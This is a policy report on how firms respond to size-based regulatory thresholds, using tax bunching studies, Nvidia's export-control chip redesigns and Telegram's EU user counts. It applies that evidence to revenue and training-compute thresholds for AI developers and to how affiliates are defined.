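Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2016), in *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms*, studied all Finnish firms from 2000 to 2013. The VAT threshold was very low, at €8,500 of yearly sales, and 90% of the firms near it had a single owner. Before 2004, a firm that crossed the threshold owed VAT on all its sales. A reform in 2004 replaced this notch with a kink, so that the tax rose gradually above the threshold. For a firm with sales of €10,000 and no deductible expenses, the reform cut the tax from €2,200 to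 €250.

Bunching didn't fall significantly after the reform, though many firms should have stopped bunching if they were doing it to avoid the tax. The estimate was 3.63 before the reform and 3.42 in the six years after it, and the difference of 0.21 was smaller than its standard error of 0.24. Bunching also didn't diverge between hairdressers and beauty salons when Finland cut the VAT rate for hairdressers from 22% to 8% between 2007 and 2011 but left the rate for beauty salons unchanged.

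In 2010 the government let small firms claim the tax relief by ticking a box instead of filing a separate form, and let firms with sales below €25,000 report once a year instead of every month. Bunching then fell sharply. Harju and colleagues estimated the cost of compliance at about €1,600 a year and concluded that firms were bunching to avoid it. They kept that conclusion in the published article, *Compliance costs vs. tax incentives* (2019).

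Pakistan made a similar change with a different result. In 2008 it gave wage earners an alternative tax schedule that in effect replaced each notch with kinks. Kleven and Waseem found that bunching disappeared at the old cutoffs and that the new kinks produced hardly any. The results probably differ because a Pakistani wage earner who passed a tax cutoff usually took on no new duties and so had nothing left to avoid once the tax stopped jumping, while in Finland the paperwork still started all at once.

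New York's threshold looks more like Finland's, because the duties of a large developer start all at once even if the fee starts near zero. The Finnish results suggest that a smoother fee wouldn't remove the incentive to stay below the threshold.

The incentive is much weaker for a developer. The €1,600 cost of VAT forms for a Finnish sole trader is 19% of €8,500, and the same share of $500 million would be $94 million a year. The highest published estimate of reporting costs under a comparable federal proposal was $815,500, less than 0.2% of $500 million. Outside audits would add to this, but they would have to cost more than $90 million a year to create a proportionate burden as large as the sole trader's.

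### Shrinking or reporting less

A firm can get below a threshold by doing less business or by under-reporting it. Both look the same in a chart of declared sizes, but their consequences differ. A firm that turns away customers loses their business and the public loses the output, whereas a firm that hides sales keeps the business and deprives the authority of revenue and information. The difference matters even more for a compute threshold, because a developer that actually stops at 10^26 operations has a slightly weaker model, while one that under-reports has a model above the threshold and avoids the safety duties that apply to it.

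A survey for HMRC, which Liu and colleagues cite in their growth study, covered more than 2,000 firms. Among unregistered businesses close to the VAT registration threshold, 20% admitted taking some action to stay under it. Of the businesses that restricted their turnover, 47% had closed or stopped advertising, 21% had turned down work, 16% had asked customers to buy the materials themselves, 10% had cut prices and 10% had split the business. Most of these are real changes in business activity, but owners are presumably more willing to tell a tax authority that they turned down work than that they hid cash.

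Costs are a better check on whether companies are limiting their sales or hiding them. A shop that hides sales still has to buy the goods, so its costs shouldn't fall as they would if it sold less. Liu and colleagues found that growth in costs slowed near the threshold much as growth in turnover did, which suggests that companies really were limiting sales. This isn't proof, because a firm that leaves sales off its books may also leave off the matching purchases. Their earlier study with Almunia found some signs of under-reporting at the same threshold, but they couldn't measure how much of the bunching this explained with the data they had.

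*Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2024) studies Pakistan's doubling of its VAT threshold from 5 million to 10 million rupees. Firms that the old threshold had held back increased their revenue by about 38% (32 log points), but their costs rose by only about 21% (19 log points). Some of the extra revenue could therefore be sales that the firms had always made and now felt safe to declare. Better profit margins on larger volumes could also explain the difference.

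Records from a third party are harder to manipulate. Most Pakistani employers report their workers' wages to the tax authority. Kleven and Waseem compared those reports with the incomes wage earners declared and estimated that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real.

They also found people who had changed the type of their income. Pakistan taxed people as self-employed if at least half of their income came from self-employment, and as wage earners, at lower rates, otherwise. More people than expected were just below the 50% mark, and fewer than expected were just above it. A developer could do something similar under a threshold that counts only AI revenue, such as the one in Anthropic's proposal or the Sanders bill, by selling a model together with other software and assigning more of the price to the software. New York avoids this by counting revenue from all lines of business.

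#### False costs in Pakistani company accounts

The clearest evidence of false reporting comes from a second study in Waseem's thesis, on Pakistani companies. In most of the years studied, a company owed either 35% of its profit or 0.5% of its sales, whichever was larger. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of sales, since 35% of 1.43 is 0.5. A company with profit below that share paid the tax on sales.

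While a company pays tax on profit, each rupee of false costs saves it 0.35 rupees. Once its declared profit falls to 1.43% of sales, it pays tax on sales instead, and further false costs save nothing. A company that inflates its costs should therefore stop at about 1.43%, and the data contain a sharp spike in the number of companies there. Companies that qualified for a 20% profit tax switched at 2.5%, and they bunched there instead.

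Real changes in production can't explain the spike. If a company's output responds to tax with an elasticity of ε, its profit rate should shift by about (0.005² / 0.35) × ε. With an elasticity of 1, that is 0.007 percentage points, a thirtieth of the width of one bin in the chart, so the companies must have been changing their accounts. *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* estimates that taxing sales instead of profit cuts evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income.

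The switching point is only a kink, but bunching there was large. People seldom change their actual work in response to a kink, but a false entry in the accounts is easy to make and has little consequence unless an auditor finds it. Audits in Pakistan were rare. Developers with audited accounts and large outside investors have less room to misstate revenue. Training compute may be easier to misstate, since financial auditors have no reason to check it.

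### Larger companies in Spain and France

In Spain, companies with more than €6 million in revenue fall under a Large Taxpayers Unit, which enforces tax law more strictly. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), as summarised by Liu and colleagues, found that companies bunched below this threshold to avoid the scrutiny. The response was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail, probably because inspectors with more time can do more with good records.

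Harju and colleagues report that the same researchers found no bunching at a kink in Spain's corporate tax rate. The researchers attributed the bunching at the €6 million line to evasion. Firms apparently had a stronger motive to avoid inspection than to avoid a higher tax rate. An AI developer with something to hide would have a similar reason to avoid becoming a "large frontier developer", whatever the fee. For a developer that already complies, closer inspection would only take staff time and add some legal risk.

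In France, many labour laws start to apply to a firm when it has 50 workers. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They fitted an economic model in which better managers run larger firms, and used it to estimate how large each firm would have been without the rules. They found that the rules imposed a cost on firms equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm with a wage bill of €2 million, that would be €46,000 a year.

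An estimate of this kind depends on how honestly firms report their headcount. Suppose that 100 firms are missing from the 50-to-55-worker range, and that 60 of them have 52 workers but declare 49. Only the other 40 have held back from hiring, so a researcher who relied on the declared figures would overstate how many jobs the rules prevented. Misreporting and reduced hiring also need different remedies, because inspectors can catch a false headcount but can't make a firm hire.

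Firms don't always respond to thresholds. Harju and colleagues cite a study of Armenia by Asatryan and Peichl that found no bunching at a VAT threshold of about €150,000, even though firms there did react to other regulatory thresholds. Harju and colleagues also found no sign that Finnish owners were splitting their firms, whereas large companies in Japan split themselves when a VAT threshold was introduced.

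### From a million companies to about ten

The estimator can't measure bunching among frontier developers because there are too few of them. Suppose ten developers have revenues between $50 million and $50 billion, spread evenly in proportional terms, so that a developer is as likely to be between $50 million and $500 million as between $500 million and $5 billion. The expected number between $450 million and $500 million is 0.15. If one developer is in that range, the excess is 0.85, or 5.6 times the expected number. An excess of 5.5 times was overwhelming evidence in Pakistan, where there were thousands of people around each cutoff, but with ten developers, one would be in that range by chance about one time in seven.

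A gap above the threshold would not help detect bunching either, because a range expected to hold 0.15 developers is usually empty anyway. More years of data would add little, since the same few companies appear each year and a fast-growing one crosses the threshold only once.

A researcher could look for bunching at the compute threshold instead, since there are more models than developers, but the sample would still be very small. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. Developers also tend to choose training run sizes that suit the available chips and budgets, so the distribution may not be smooth even without a law. Outsiders must estimate the compute of most models, and an estimate that is off by 10% can't show whether a run ended just below the threshold or just above it.

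The size of the response doesn't carry over to AI developers either. Spain's €6 million threshold is the highest one here with a measured response, and it is less than a fiftieth of New York's $500 million. Even at the same threshold, more formal businesses seem to respond less. In Finland, the bunching estimate was 3.7 for sole proprietors and 2.1 for corporations.

AI developers also differ greatly from small businesses in how they grow. A British company whose revenue grows by 7% a year takes almost five years to get from £59,000 to £81,000, roughly the range over which Liu and colleagues saw growth slow before the VAT threshold. A developer that doubles its revenue every year makes the same proportional increase in five and a half months. The owner of a small business can also decide to stay small for good, and many seem to. In Finland, firms just below the threshold had no growth on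 average from 2005 to 2013, while similar firms in Sweden, which had no VAT threshold at the time, grew by 10–15% a year. Investors who paid for an AI company's growth would be very unlikely to accept a decision to stay small.

The motives for bunching seen in other industries are more likely to apply to AI developers than the numerical estimates are. Firms in several countries have stayed below thresholds to avoid tax, paperwork or inspection, and New York's threshold combines a fee with paperwork and inspection. A developer whose revenue would level off near $500 million has much the same choice as a British shop near the £90,000 VAT threshold. Such a developer will probably respond to some extent, but one whose revenue is doubling every year will probably respond very little.

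A regulator that wants to know whether a particular developer is gaming the threshold will have to examine that company directly. It could start by comparing the company's costs with its sales, as Liu and colleagues did for British firms. If a developer's declared revenue stalls at $490 million while its spending on chips to serve customers keeps rising, the regulator has reason to look at its contracts. This pattern wouldn't prove gaming, because AI companies often buy computing power well before they have the sales to pay for it.

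## What technology firms have done at thresholds

There are too few AI developers to estimate bunching, so the most useful evidence about large technology companies comes from individual cases. Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to fit under US export limits. Since early 2024, the messaging service Telegram has reported a European user count below the threshold for the EU's strictest platform rules. Both companies had far more at stake than a developer facing a small regulatory fee. These cases show how technology companies can act near a threshold, but not how often AI developers will do the same.

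### Chips built to an export limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. The rule covered only chips that reached both of two limits. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the first, a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second or more to and from other chips. The second was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second therefore scores 4,800.

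US export rules restricted a chip only if it reached limits on both transfer rate and processing performance, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. Its A100 had a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. The A800, which Nvidia sold in China instead, ran at 400, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Fortune (2023) reported that the H800, the Chinese version of the newer H100, was also below 600. Nvidia left the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic the same as the H100's, which gives it a performance score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. A developer in New York can similarly choose whether to stay under the revenue threshold or the compute threshold.

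An Nvidia spokesperson said that the A800 "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control". Customers gained nothing from the chip's slower connection, so the rule is the only plausible explanation for it. But a chip that falls below a threshold wasn't necessarily designed to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* mentions that AMD expected to keep selling its MI100 in China, and AMD had launched that chip two years before the restrictions.

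The A800's transfer rate was also a third below the limit of 600 gigabytes a second. A researcher who looked for bunching only between 550 and 600 would have missed one of the clearest cases of a company designing a product to stay under a legal limit.

#### Why this was lawful

A published limit defines what companies may sell, so they can lawfully design a product to fit under it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Nvidia as having "legally developed" its chips for China. Selling a chip as a 400-gigabyte-per-second model when the buyer could restore its full speed with new software would have been concealment. It would also have broken the 2022 rule, which covered any chip that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

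Regulators can also respond much more easily when a company openly designs around a threshold than when it misreports. Nvidia had to tell customers its chips' specifications, so the Commerce Department could see what the company had changed and rewrite the rule. A developer can legally shrink a training run to stay under New York's threshold, but under-reporting a larger run is illegal, and the state may never find out about it.

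#### The 2023 rewrite and later rounds

The department responded a year later, in October 2023, by dropping the transfer rate as a test. It had concluded that the redesigned chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", CSET reports. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security described the second test in a release as "designed to preempt future workarounds".

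The density test stops a manufacturer from avoiding the licence requirement by making smaller chips. For example, a chip that scores 5,000 on 800 square millimetres has a density of 6.25. A chip half that size scores only 2,500, but its density is the same, so it still needs a licence. The rule also counts all the chips on one circuit board together, much as a grouping rule does with related companies.

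Nvidia responded with three more chips, the H20, L20 and L2, according to TweakTown. Under the new rule's lower tier, exporters had to notify the government before selling a data-centre chip to China. That tier started at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 had a density of about 2.9, so the 2,400 threshold applied, and its score of 2,368 was just over 1% below it.

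Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, admitted that export controls had traditionally worked this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control*. But she warned companies that if they redesigned an AI chip around a particular line, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Martin 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*).

The next change took much longer. The government began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025. That August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 there in return for a 25% share. In January 2026, the department moved chips with scores below 21,000, including the H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

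Nvidia's case is strong evidence that a large company will redesign a product to stay under a threshold when the change costs little and access to a whole market depends on it. Fortune put the sales at risk at $400 million a quarter, or $1.6 billion a year, which is 800 times the hypothetical $2 million fee used earlier. The case also shows the value of being able to tighten a rule, as the Commerce Department did after Nvidia modified its chips. The House bill rules out lowering the compute threshold, so the department couldn't respond the same way if developers trimmed their training runs.

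### Telegram's user count

The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, elections and public security, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). They also pay a supervisory fee. Each company counts its own users and must publish the number every six months.

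Telegram reported 41 million EU users in February 2024, 9% below the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. That August it replaced the number with a statement that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million". A European Commission official said that omitting the exact figure itself breached the Act, according to Bloomberg's *EU Builds Case to Place Telegram Under Stricter Content Scrutiny* (2024). Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* uses the same phrase for February 2026, again without a number.

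#### Who counts as a user

The Act's platform rules don't cover private messaging, so Telegram counts only people who use what it calls "non-essential elements" of its service. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that Telegram had 50.7 million monthly Android users in just seven EU countries between February and July 2024. If these were Telegram's only EU users, 89% of them would have to use its public groups and channels for it to reach the 45 million threshold. Including iPhone users and the other twenty countries would lower that share. But Similarweb can't distinguish people who open public channels from those who only send private messages, and Telegram replied that a "significant number" of its users never open the groups.

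Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón (2026), in *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA*, argue that Telegram's user count may be too narrow. Under the Commission's guidance, anyone who sees a platform's content counts as a user, and people can view public Telegram channels without subscribing. But the guidance isn't binding, and by July 2026 the Commission had not used its power to set a binding method.

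They also find it suspicious that the EU figure stayed under the line while Telegram's worldwide user base passed one billion, up from the 900 million it had claimed earlier. If its public EU audience had grown by the same proportion, 41 million would have become about 45.6 million. This is weak evidence, because growth in Europe may have been slower and 45.6 million is barely above the line.

#### The regulators' response

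The European Commission's Joint Research Centre began investigating Telegram's true user numbers in 2024, according to Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation*. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission could count all of Telegram's users if necessary, which would remove the benefit of a narrow definition, but it has not done so.

Belgium's telecoms regulator, BIPT, supervises Telegram because the company's legal representative is in Brussels. In August 2024 BIPT told Euronews that different ways of counting users gave different results, but that it had seen no figure above the 45 million threshold (*Telegram still doesn't meet large platform requirements under DSA*, 2024). In February 2025 it still thought Telegram was unlikely to exceed the threshold (Kroet, *Whatsapp faces strictest EU platform rules, but not Telegram*, 2025). BIPT's *Aggregated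 Annual Activity Report on the DSA for Belgium in 2025* records further questions about how to calculate and publish user numbers, without naming a company. Telegram was still not on the Commission's list of services subject to the DSA's strictest rules in August 2026, when the addition of ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox brought the total to 28.

Other companies have reported user numbers no more than 4% above the threshold. Roblox declared 46.6 million users (Rijo, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026), and WhatsApp reported 46.8 million in February 2025. WhatsApp is the closer comparison because it also combines private messaging with public channels, and its owner, Meta, could presumably have looked for a narrower way to count. WhatsApp's strictest duties did not start at once, either, because the Commission designated it only in January 2026, eleven months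 after it reported the number (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026).

Telegram's statements could reflect either an honest but narrow count or concealment. No authority has publicly found that it falsified its figures, but the dispute has lasted more than two years because the company holds the data and the counting method is open to argument. A developer that counts its own training operations would have the same advantage over a regulator.

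### Training compute near the legal lines

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the laws in New York and California set their thresholds at 10^26. If developers were avoiding these thresholds, public estimates of training compute from the research institute Epoch AI might show many models just below them.

Developers have built many models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives Epoch AI's counts of such models as 4 at the end of 2023, 24 a year later and about 30 in April 2025. About 20 models therefore crossed the threshold in the year after the EU agreed on the Act in December 2023. This is only modest evidence against avoidance, because the duties didn't start until August 2025 and developers had little to gain from staying below the threshold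 before then.

The pattern around 10^26 operations looks more suspicious at first. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above that threshold. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 operations. If training compute had followed its trend of growing 4.6-fold a year, the largest model of 2024 would have used about 2.3 × 10^26, but the largest in the database for that year was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a month later xAI released Grok-3, the first model above the threshold.

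The order probably didn't cause the delay. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced in early January that Grok-3 had finished its main training stage, so xAI did most of the computing while the order was still in force. The order required only reporting, which is a weak reason to hold back a flagship model. A developer that wanted to stay below 10^26 also had no reason to stop at 38% of that threshold.

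#### Why the data can't settle it

Epoch AI estimates most models' training compute from clues such as model size, the amount of data, and the number of chips and how long they ran. Estimates based on chips can vary by a factor of 2.3 depending only on which utilisation rate is chosen from Denain and Wu's range.

There are also few models to study. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 implies about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and about 22 between 10^26 and 10^27. If the models in each group are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, two or three would fall within 10% below 10^26 by chance. A researcher would need to find at least six there to reject chance as the explanation at the usual 5% level.

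Estimation errors would hide even a real cluster. Suppose five developers deliberately stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 and estimates can be off by a factor of two in either direction. The estimates for their models could then fall anywhere from 4.75 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26, among those for about 23 other models, so nobody could pick out the five.

There is also no single way to count training computation. Epoch AI includes the main training stage and later ones but leaves out the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU's Act includes. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. If the same share applied to a model that Epoch AI lists at 8 × 10^25, the full total would be about 1.07 × 10^26. The model would be under the 10^26 threshold in Epoch AI's database but over it under a broader rule.

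A model that is actually below a threshold may be there for reasons other than avoiding it. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger one because the smaller one is cheaper to run, and better training methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires.

#### The forecast and the count

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They projected the total computing power available for AI and assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release. They divided that amount among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions. The table shows the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contained 90% of results.

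| End of year | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The April 2025 count fits the forecast well. The number of models above 10^25 had risen by about six in three and a half months. At that pace it would have reached about 45 by the end of the year, matching the forecast's median. Only two models were above 10^26 then, too few to test the forecast in the second column. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is higher than Kumar and Manning's median of 24 but well within their range.

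According to the forecasting paper, regulation could make developers less willing to release models above a threshold, in which case the forecast would be too high. Such avoidance would be hard to detect from the count at the end of 2026. If a quarter of the 24 expected models stayed below 10^26, the count would be 18, which is within the forecast range of 12 to 38. The count could also be low because the database includes only notable models.

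Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that rises with the size of the largest model. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Such a threshold keeps the regulator's workload stable, but it makes avoidance easier for a developer just below it. The developer can train larger models as the threshold rises without crossing it, whereas staying below a fixed threshold would leave it further behind its rivals every year.

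No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has deliberately kept a training run or its revenue below a legal threshold. This does little to show that none has, because the relevant evidence, such as a plan for a longer run or a message that mentions the threshold, would mostly be inside the company. Nvidia had to tell customers how fast its chips were, but a developer can sell access to a model without telling anyone how many operations were used to train it.

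### Developers close to a line

In New York, a developer can gain by staying just under the compute or revenue threshold only if it is above the other or soon will be. Few companies are in that position. The French developer Mistral is probably one of the closest to the revenue threshold of $500 million. It reported annualised revenue of more than $400 million in early 2026 and was growing quickly, so its revenue for the year could fall on either side. It would owe the charge only if it had also crossed the compute threshold. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses, was further away, with annualised revenue of about $240 million at the end of 2025.

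The most likely candidates on compute are large companies that started training their own big models late. Microsoft said in August 2025 that it had trained its MAI-1-preview model on about 15,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need more than six months to perform 10^26 operations, so the model was probably below that threshold. Microsoft may well have crossed it since with larger clusters. It would have had little reason to stay below it to avoid a $2 million fee, which is less than four minutes of its revenue.

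## Splitting a company and counting related companies together

A developer can also try to get under a revenue threshold by splitting into smaller companies. A split on paper doesn't lose sales, as turning customers away does, or weaken the model, as trimming a training run does. Whether it works depends on how the law groups related companies. Firms in Japan and the Netherlands, where the grouping rules were easy to avoid, have split to save modest amounts of tax.

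### Firms that split in Japan and the Netherlands

Japan introduced a 3% VAT in April 1989 and gave small firms an easier way to file. In most industries, a firm with yearly sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could assume that its purchases came to 80% of its sales, instead of adding up the VAT it had paid. It owed 3% of the remaining 20%, or 0.6% of sales.

A firm gained from this scheme if its real purchases were below 80% of sales. A firm with sales of 500 million yen and purchases of 325 million would normally owe 5.25 million yen, but under the scheme it owed 3 million, saving 2.25 million yen ($15,000) a year. A company with sales of 1 billion yen couldn't use the scheme, but if it split into two equal companies, they could save 4.5 million yen a year between them.

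Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, looked for such splits among publicly traded Japanese companies and their subsidiaries. Onji compared the sizes of 13,760 corporations in the 1988 financial year with those of 15,901 in 1990, after reweighting the 1990 group to match the 1988 mix of industries, regions, ages and staff numbers. The share of corporations with sales between 400 and 500 million yen was 8.7% higher in 1990 than in 1988, and the share between 500 million and 1 billion yen was 5% lower. Onji found no such shift between 1998 and 2000, when Japan no longer had a threshold at 500 million yen.

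The gap above the threshold extended to about 1.08 billion yen. No firm would give up half of its sales to save $15,000, but a firm with 1 billion yen in sales could split in two without losing any sales. The width of the gap therefore points to splitting rather than slower growth.

Onji then examined 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. If parents were splitting, more of their new subsidiaries should have had sales below 500 million yen. Subsidiaries founded in the first two years of the tax were 7.3 percentage points more likely to be that small than those founded before the reform, after adjusting for industry, economic growth and other factors. Onji estimated that tax avoidance explained 10.7% of the new subsidiaries from July 1988 to March 1991, or 12.7% by a second method.

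Some groups acted before the tax started. The trucking group S-Line founded a company in November 1988, while the bill was passing the lower house. The new company had the same address, telephone number and representative as an existing subsidiary. Together they had sales of 529 million yen, so a single company would have been 29 million yen over the threshold.

In the example above, a firm at the threshold saved 0.45% of sales. The hypothetical $2 million fee for AI developers is about the same proportion, at 0.4% of $500 million. But only the smaller parent companies in Onji's sample responded measurably. Japan's rule against splitting was also weak. It could combine a new company with its parent only if the parent had founded it by contributing assets and related parties closely held its shares, so a parent could avoid the rule by contributing cash instead.

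Neither of Onji's methods detects splits directly, and a small new subsidiary may simply be a new business. The abstract of the published version, *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (2009), reports the clustering below the threshold but not the estimate of how many subsidiaries came from splitting.

*Tax-motivated firm splitting* (Massenz, 2025) came closer to observing splits by using Dutch records that link companies to the people who own and manage them. From 2009, Dutch companies paid 20% tax on profit up to €200,000 and 25.5% on profit above it. The threshold is only a kink, but splitting still saves tax because each company gets its own €200,000 at the lower rate. An owner with €400,000 in profit could save €11,000 a year by dividing it equally between two companies.

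Massenz compared companies that had made €175,000 to €300,000 before the change with companies that had made €100,000 to €175,000 and so had less to gain. The number of companies per owner rose by 0.4% more in the first group, or about four extra companies for every thousand owners. The increase appeared only in 2012, when the Netherlands stopped requiring €18,000 in capital for a new company. Total assets and staff numbers didn't change, so the owners probably divided existing businesses rather than starting new ones.

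The response was small partly because the saving was small. At a profit of €250,000, a split saved €2,750 a year, and setting up a company cost about €2,000. Many owners with several companies could also get the benefit of splitting without founding another, because Dutch law let a parent with at least 95% of a subsidiary choose between joint and separate tax returns. The share of companies filing jointly fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 56%.

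### Ownership, control and economic links

Lawmakers can define a group by who owns its companies, by who controls them, or by how closely they work together.

The Sanders draft in the U.S. Senate groups companies by ownership. It borrows section 52 of the Internal Revenue Code (*Special rules*), which treats related companies as one employer. Section 52 takes its definition of a group from section 1563 (*Definitions and special rules*), but lowers the cutoff for parents and subsidiaries from 80% to "more than 50 percent". A company belongs to its parent's group if the parent holds more than half of either its votes or its value.

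The rule for companies with the same individual owners is stricter. They form a group only if five or fewer people together hold at least 80% of each company and those people's overlapping stakes add up to more than 50%. A person's overlapping stake is the smaller of their two stakes. If Ann owns 60% of one lab and 30% of another, and Ben owns 30% of the first and 60% of the second, they hold 90% of each and their overlap is 30% + 30% = 60%, so the labs form a group. If the stakes are 70% and 20% instead of 60% and 30%, they still hold 90% of each, but the overlap is only 40%, so the labs count separately.

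The 80% requirement leaves a large gap for start-ups. If the same three founders hold 75% of the votes and value of each of two labs, and different investors hold the rest, the labs aren't a group even though the founders run both. A parent that owns exactly half of a lab also falls outside the rule, unless it has an option to buy more. Section 1563 counts shares under option as already owned.

The Sanders tax could itself break up a group of related companies. If a parent owned all of an AI company, the Treasury's new shares would reduce the parent's stake to exactly 50%, which is not "more than 50 percent". On the draft's wording, the parent could then start another AI business without having the taxed company's receipts counted with those of the new business.

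Under a control test, companies belong together if one can direct the other or the same person directs both, whatever their shareholdings. New York's law and the House bill use this test, but neither defines control. US securities regulations, which define an affiliate in almost the same words as New York's law, treat control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or other means.

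After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company's equity but had the power to appoint its directors. A control test would therefore treat the two as related, but a test based on the value of shares would not. However, the result of a control test is harder to predict, because a regulator has to study board seats, vetoes and contracts before it can decide.

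Britain's tax authority, HMRC, can issue a direction that treats separate businesses as one for VAT if their separation is artificial. This depends on how close their financial, economic and organisational links are. According to HMRC's *Disaggregation*, the authority doesn't have to prove that the owners intended to avoid VAT, but it must prove that the separation resulted in avoidance.

This test can reach companies without common owners, but it is hard to apply. In *Francis & Anor v Revenue & Customs* (2006), a husband owned a hair salon on the ground floor of a building in London and his wife ran a beauty salon in the basement. Each salon had yearly turnover of £50,000 to £55,000, below the VAT threshold at the time. They shared an entrance, a telephone number, a price list, gift vouchers and the trading name "Head to Toe". An HMRC officer decided that the two salons were one business.

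The tribunal overturned the direction. The officer believed each salon had paid some of the shared bills in full, but the salons had split every bill equally. She had also assumed, without comparing their appointment books, that they had the same customers. The salons saved money by sharing things, which was an economic link, but they had no common managers or staff and neither financed the other. The tribunal held that HMRC needed close links of all three types. It relied on an EU directive that no longer binds Britain, so a tribunal today might be less strict with HMRC.

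A British direction applies only from the day HMRC issues it, or a later date. If New York had the same rule and took two years to prove that a split was artificial, the developer would keep $4 million in avoided fees. A control test with a penalty for past years would reduce what a developer could gain by splitting.

### How the AI bills define an affiliate

New York's law, as published by the State Senate, covers any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". This includes a direct parent, a holding company three levels up and a sister company.

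New York also defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Suppose four founders each hold 15% of two labs. None of them controls either lab alone, but if they always vote together, New York could treat them as one person who controls both with 60% of the votes. This would close the gap that the 80% rule leaves in the Sanders draft. But the law doesn't define "acting in concert", so the state would probably have to show an agreement or a pattern of joint decisions.

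The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate much more narrowly on its face. An affiliate is an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", is controlled that way, or is under common control through the intermediary. The definition doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, a parent that directly holds all of a lab's shares is not the lab's affiliate, but it becomes one if it holds them through a holding company.

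Whether a parent company counts as an affiliate could decide whether a developer pays. Suppose that over 36 months a lab spends $800 million on training and earns $40 million, while its direct parent spends $4 billion on AI development and earns $3 billion selling access to the lab's models. Together they are far above the bill's thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. If the parent isn't an affiliate, the lab is below both thresholds and avoids the fee and the yearly audit.

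A court might well reject the literal reading, because it makes no sense to count a distant parent but not an immediate one, and the bill is clearly adding affiliates together to measure the whole business. But a company's lawyers could argue that Congress left out the words "directly or indirectly", which New York included. Congress could settle the matter by adding them.

The Sanders draft uses control only in its definition of an AI data centre. Buildings on connected sites count as one data centre if the same entity, or entities under common control, own or operate them. Two neighbouring 15-megawatt halls that belong to sister companies therefore count as one 30-megawatt data centre, above the draft's 20-megawatt cutoff. A site below the cutoff still qualifies if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale".

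#### Timing and disclosure

New York's law doesn't specify the date on which a company must be an affiliate for its revenue to count. If a group sells a subsidiary on 20 December, it could argue that the subsidiary's sales no longer count towards that year's total. Under section 1563, which applies for some tax purposes, a company that leaves a group before 31 December still counts as a member if it belonged for at least half of the days before then. New York's office could adopt a similar rule.

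The office will also learn about ownership from disclosure statements. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. The list of past owners would help the office detect a recent split. A publicly traded developer needs to list only owners of 50% or more.

But only large frontier developers have to file. A company that has split and believes each half is below the threshold will file nothing, so the office would have to find it through news reports, court records or a rival's complaint. Requiring a short ownership statement from every frontier developer would give the office a starting point for finding such companies.

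### Hard cases

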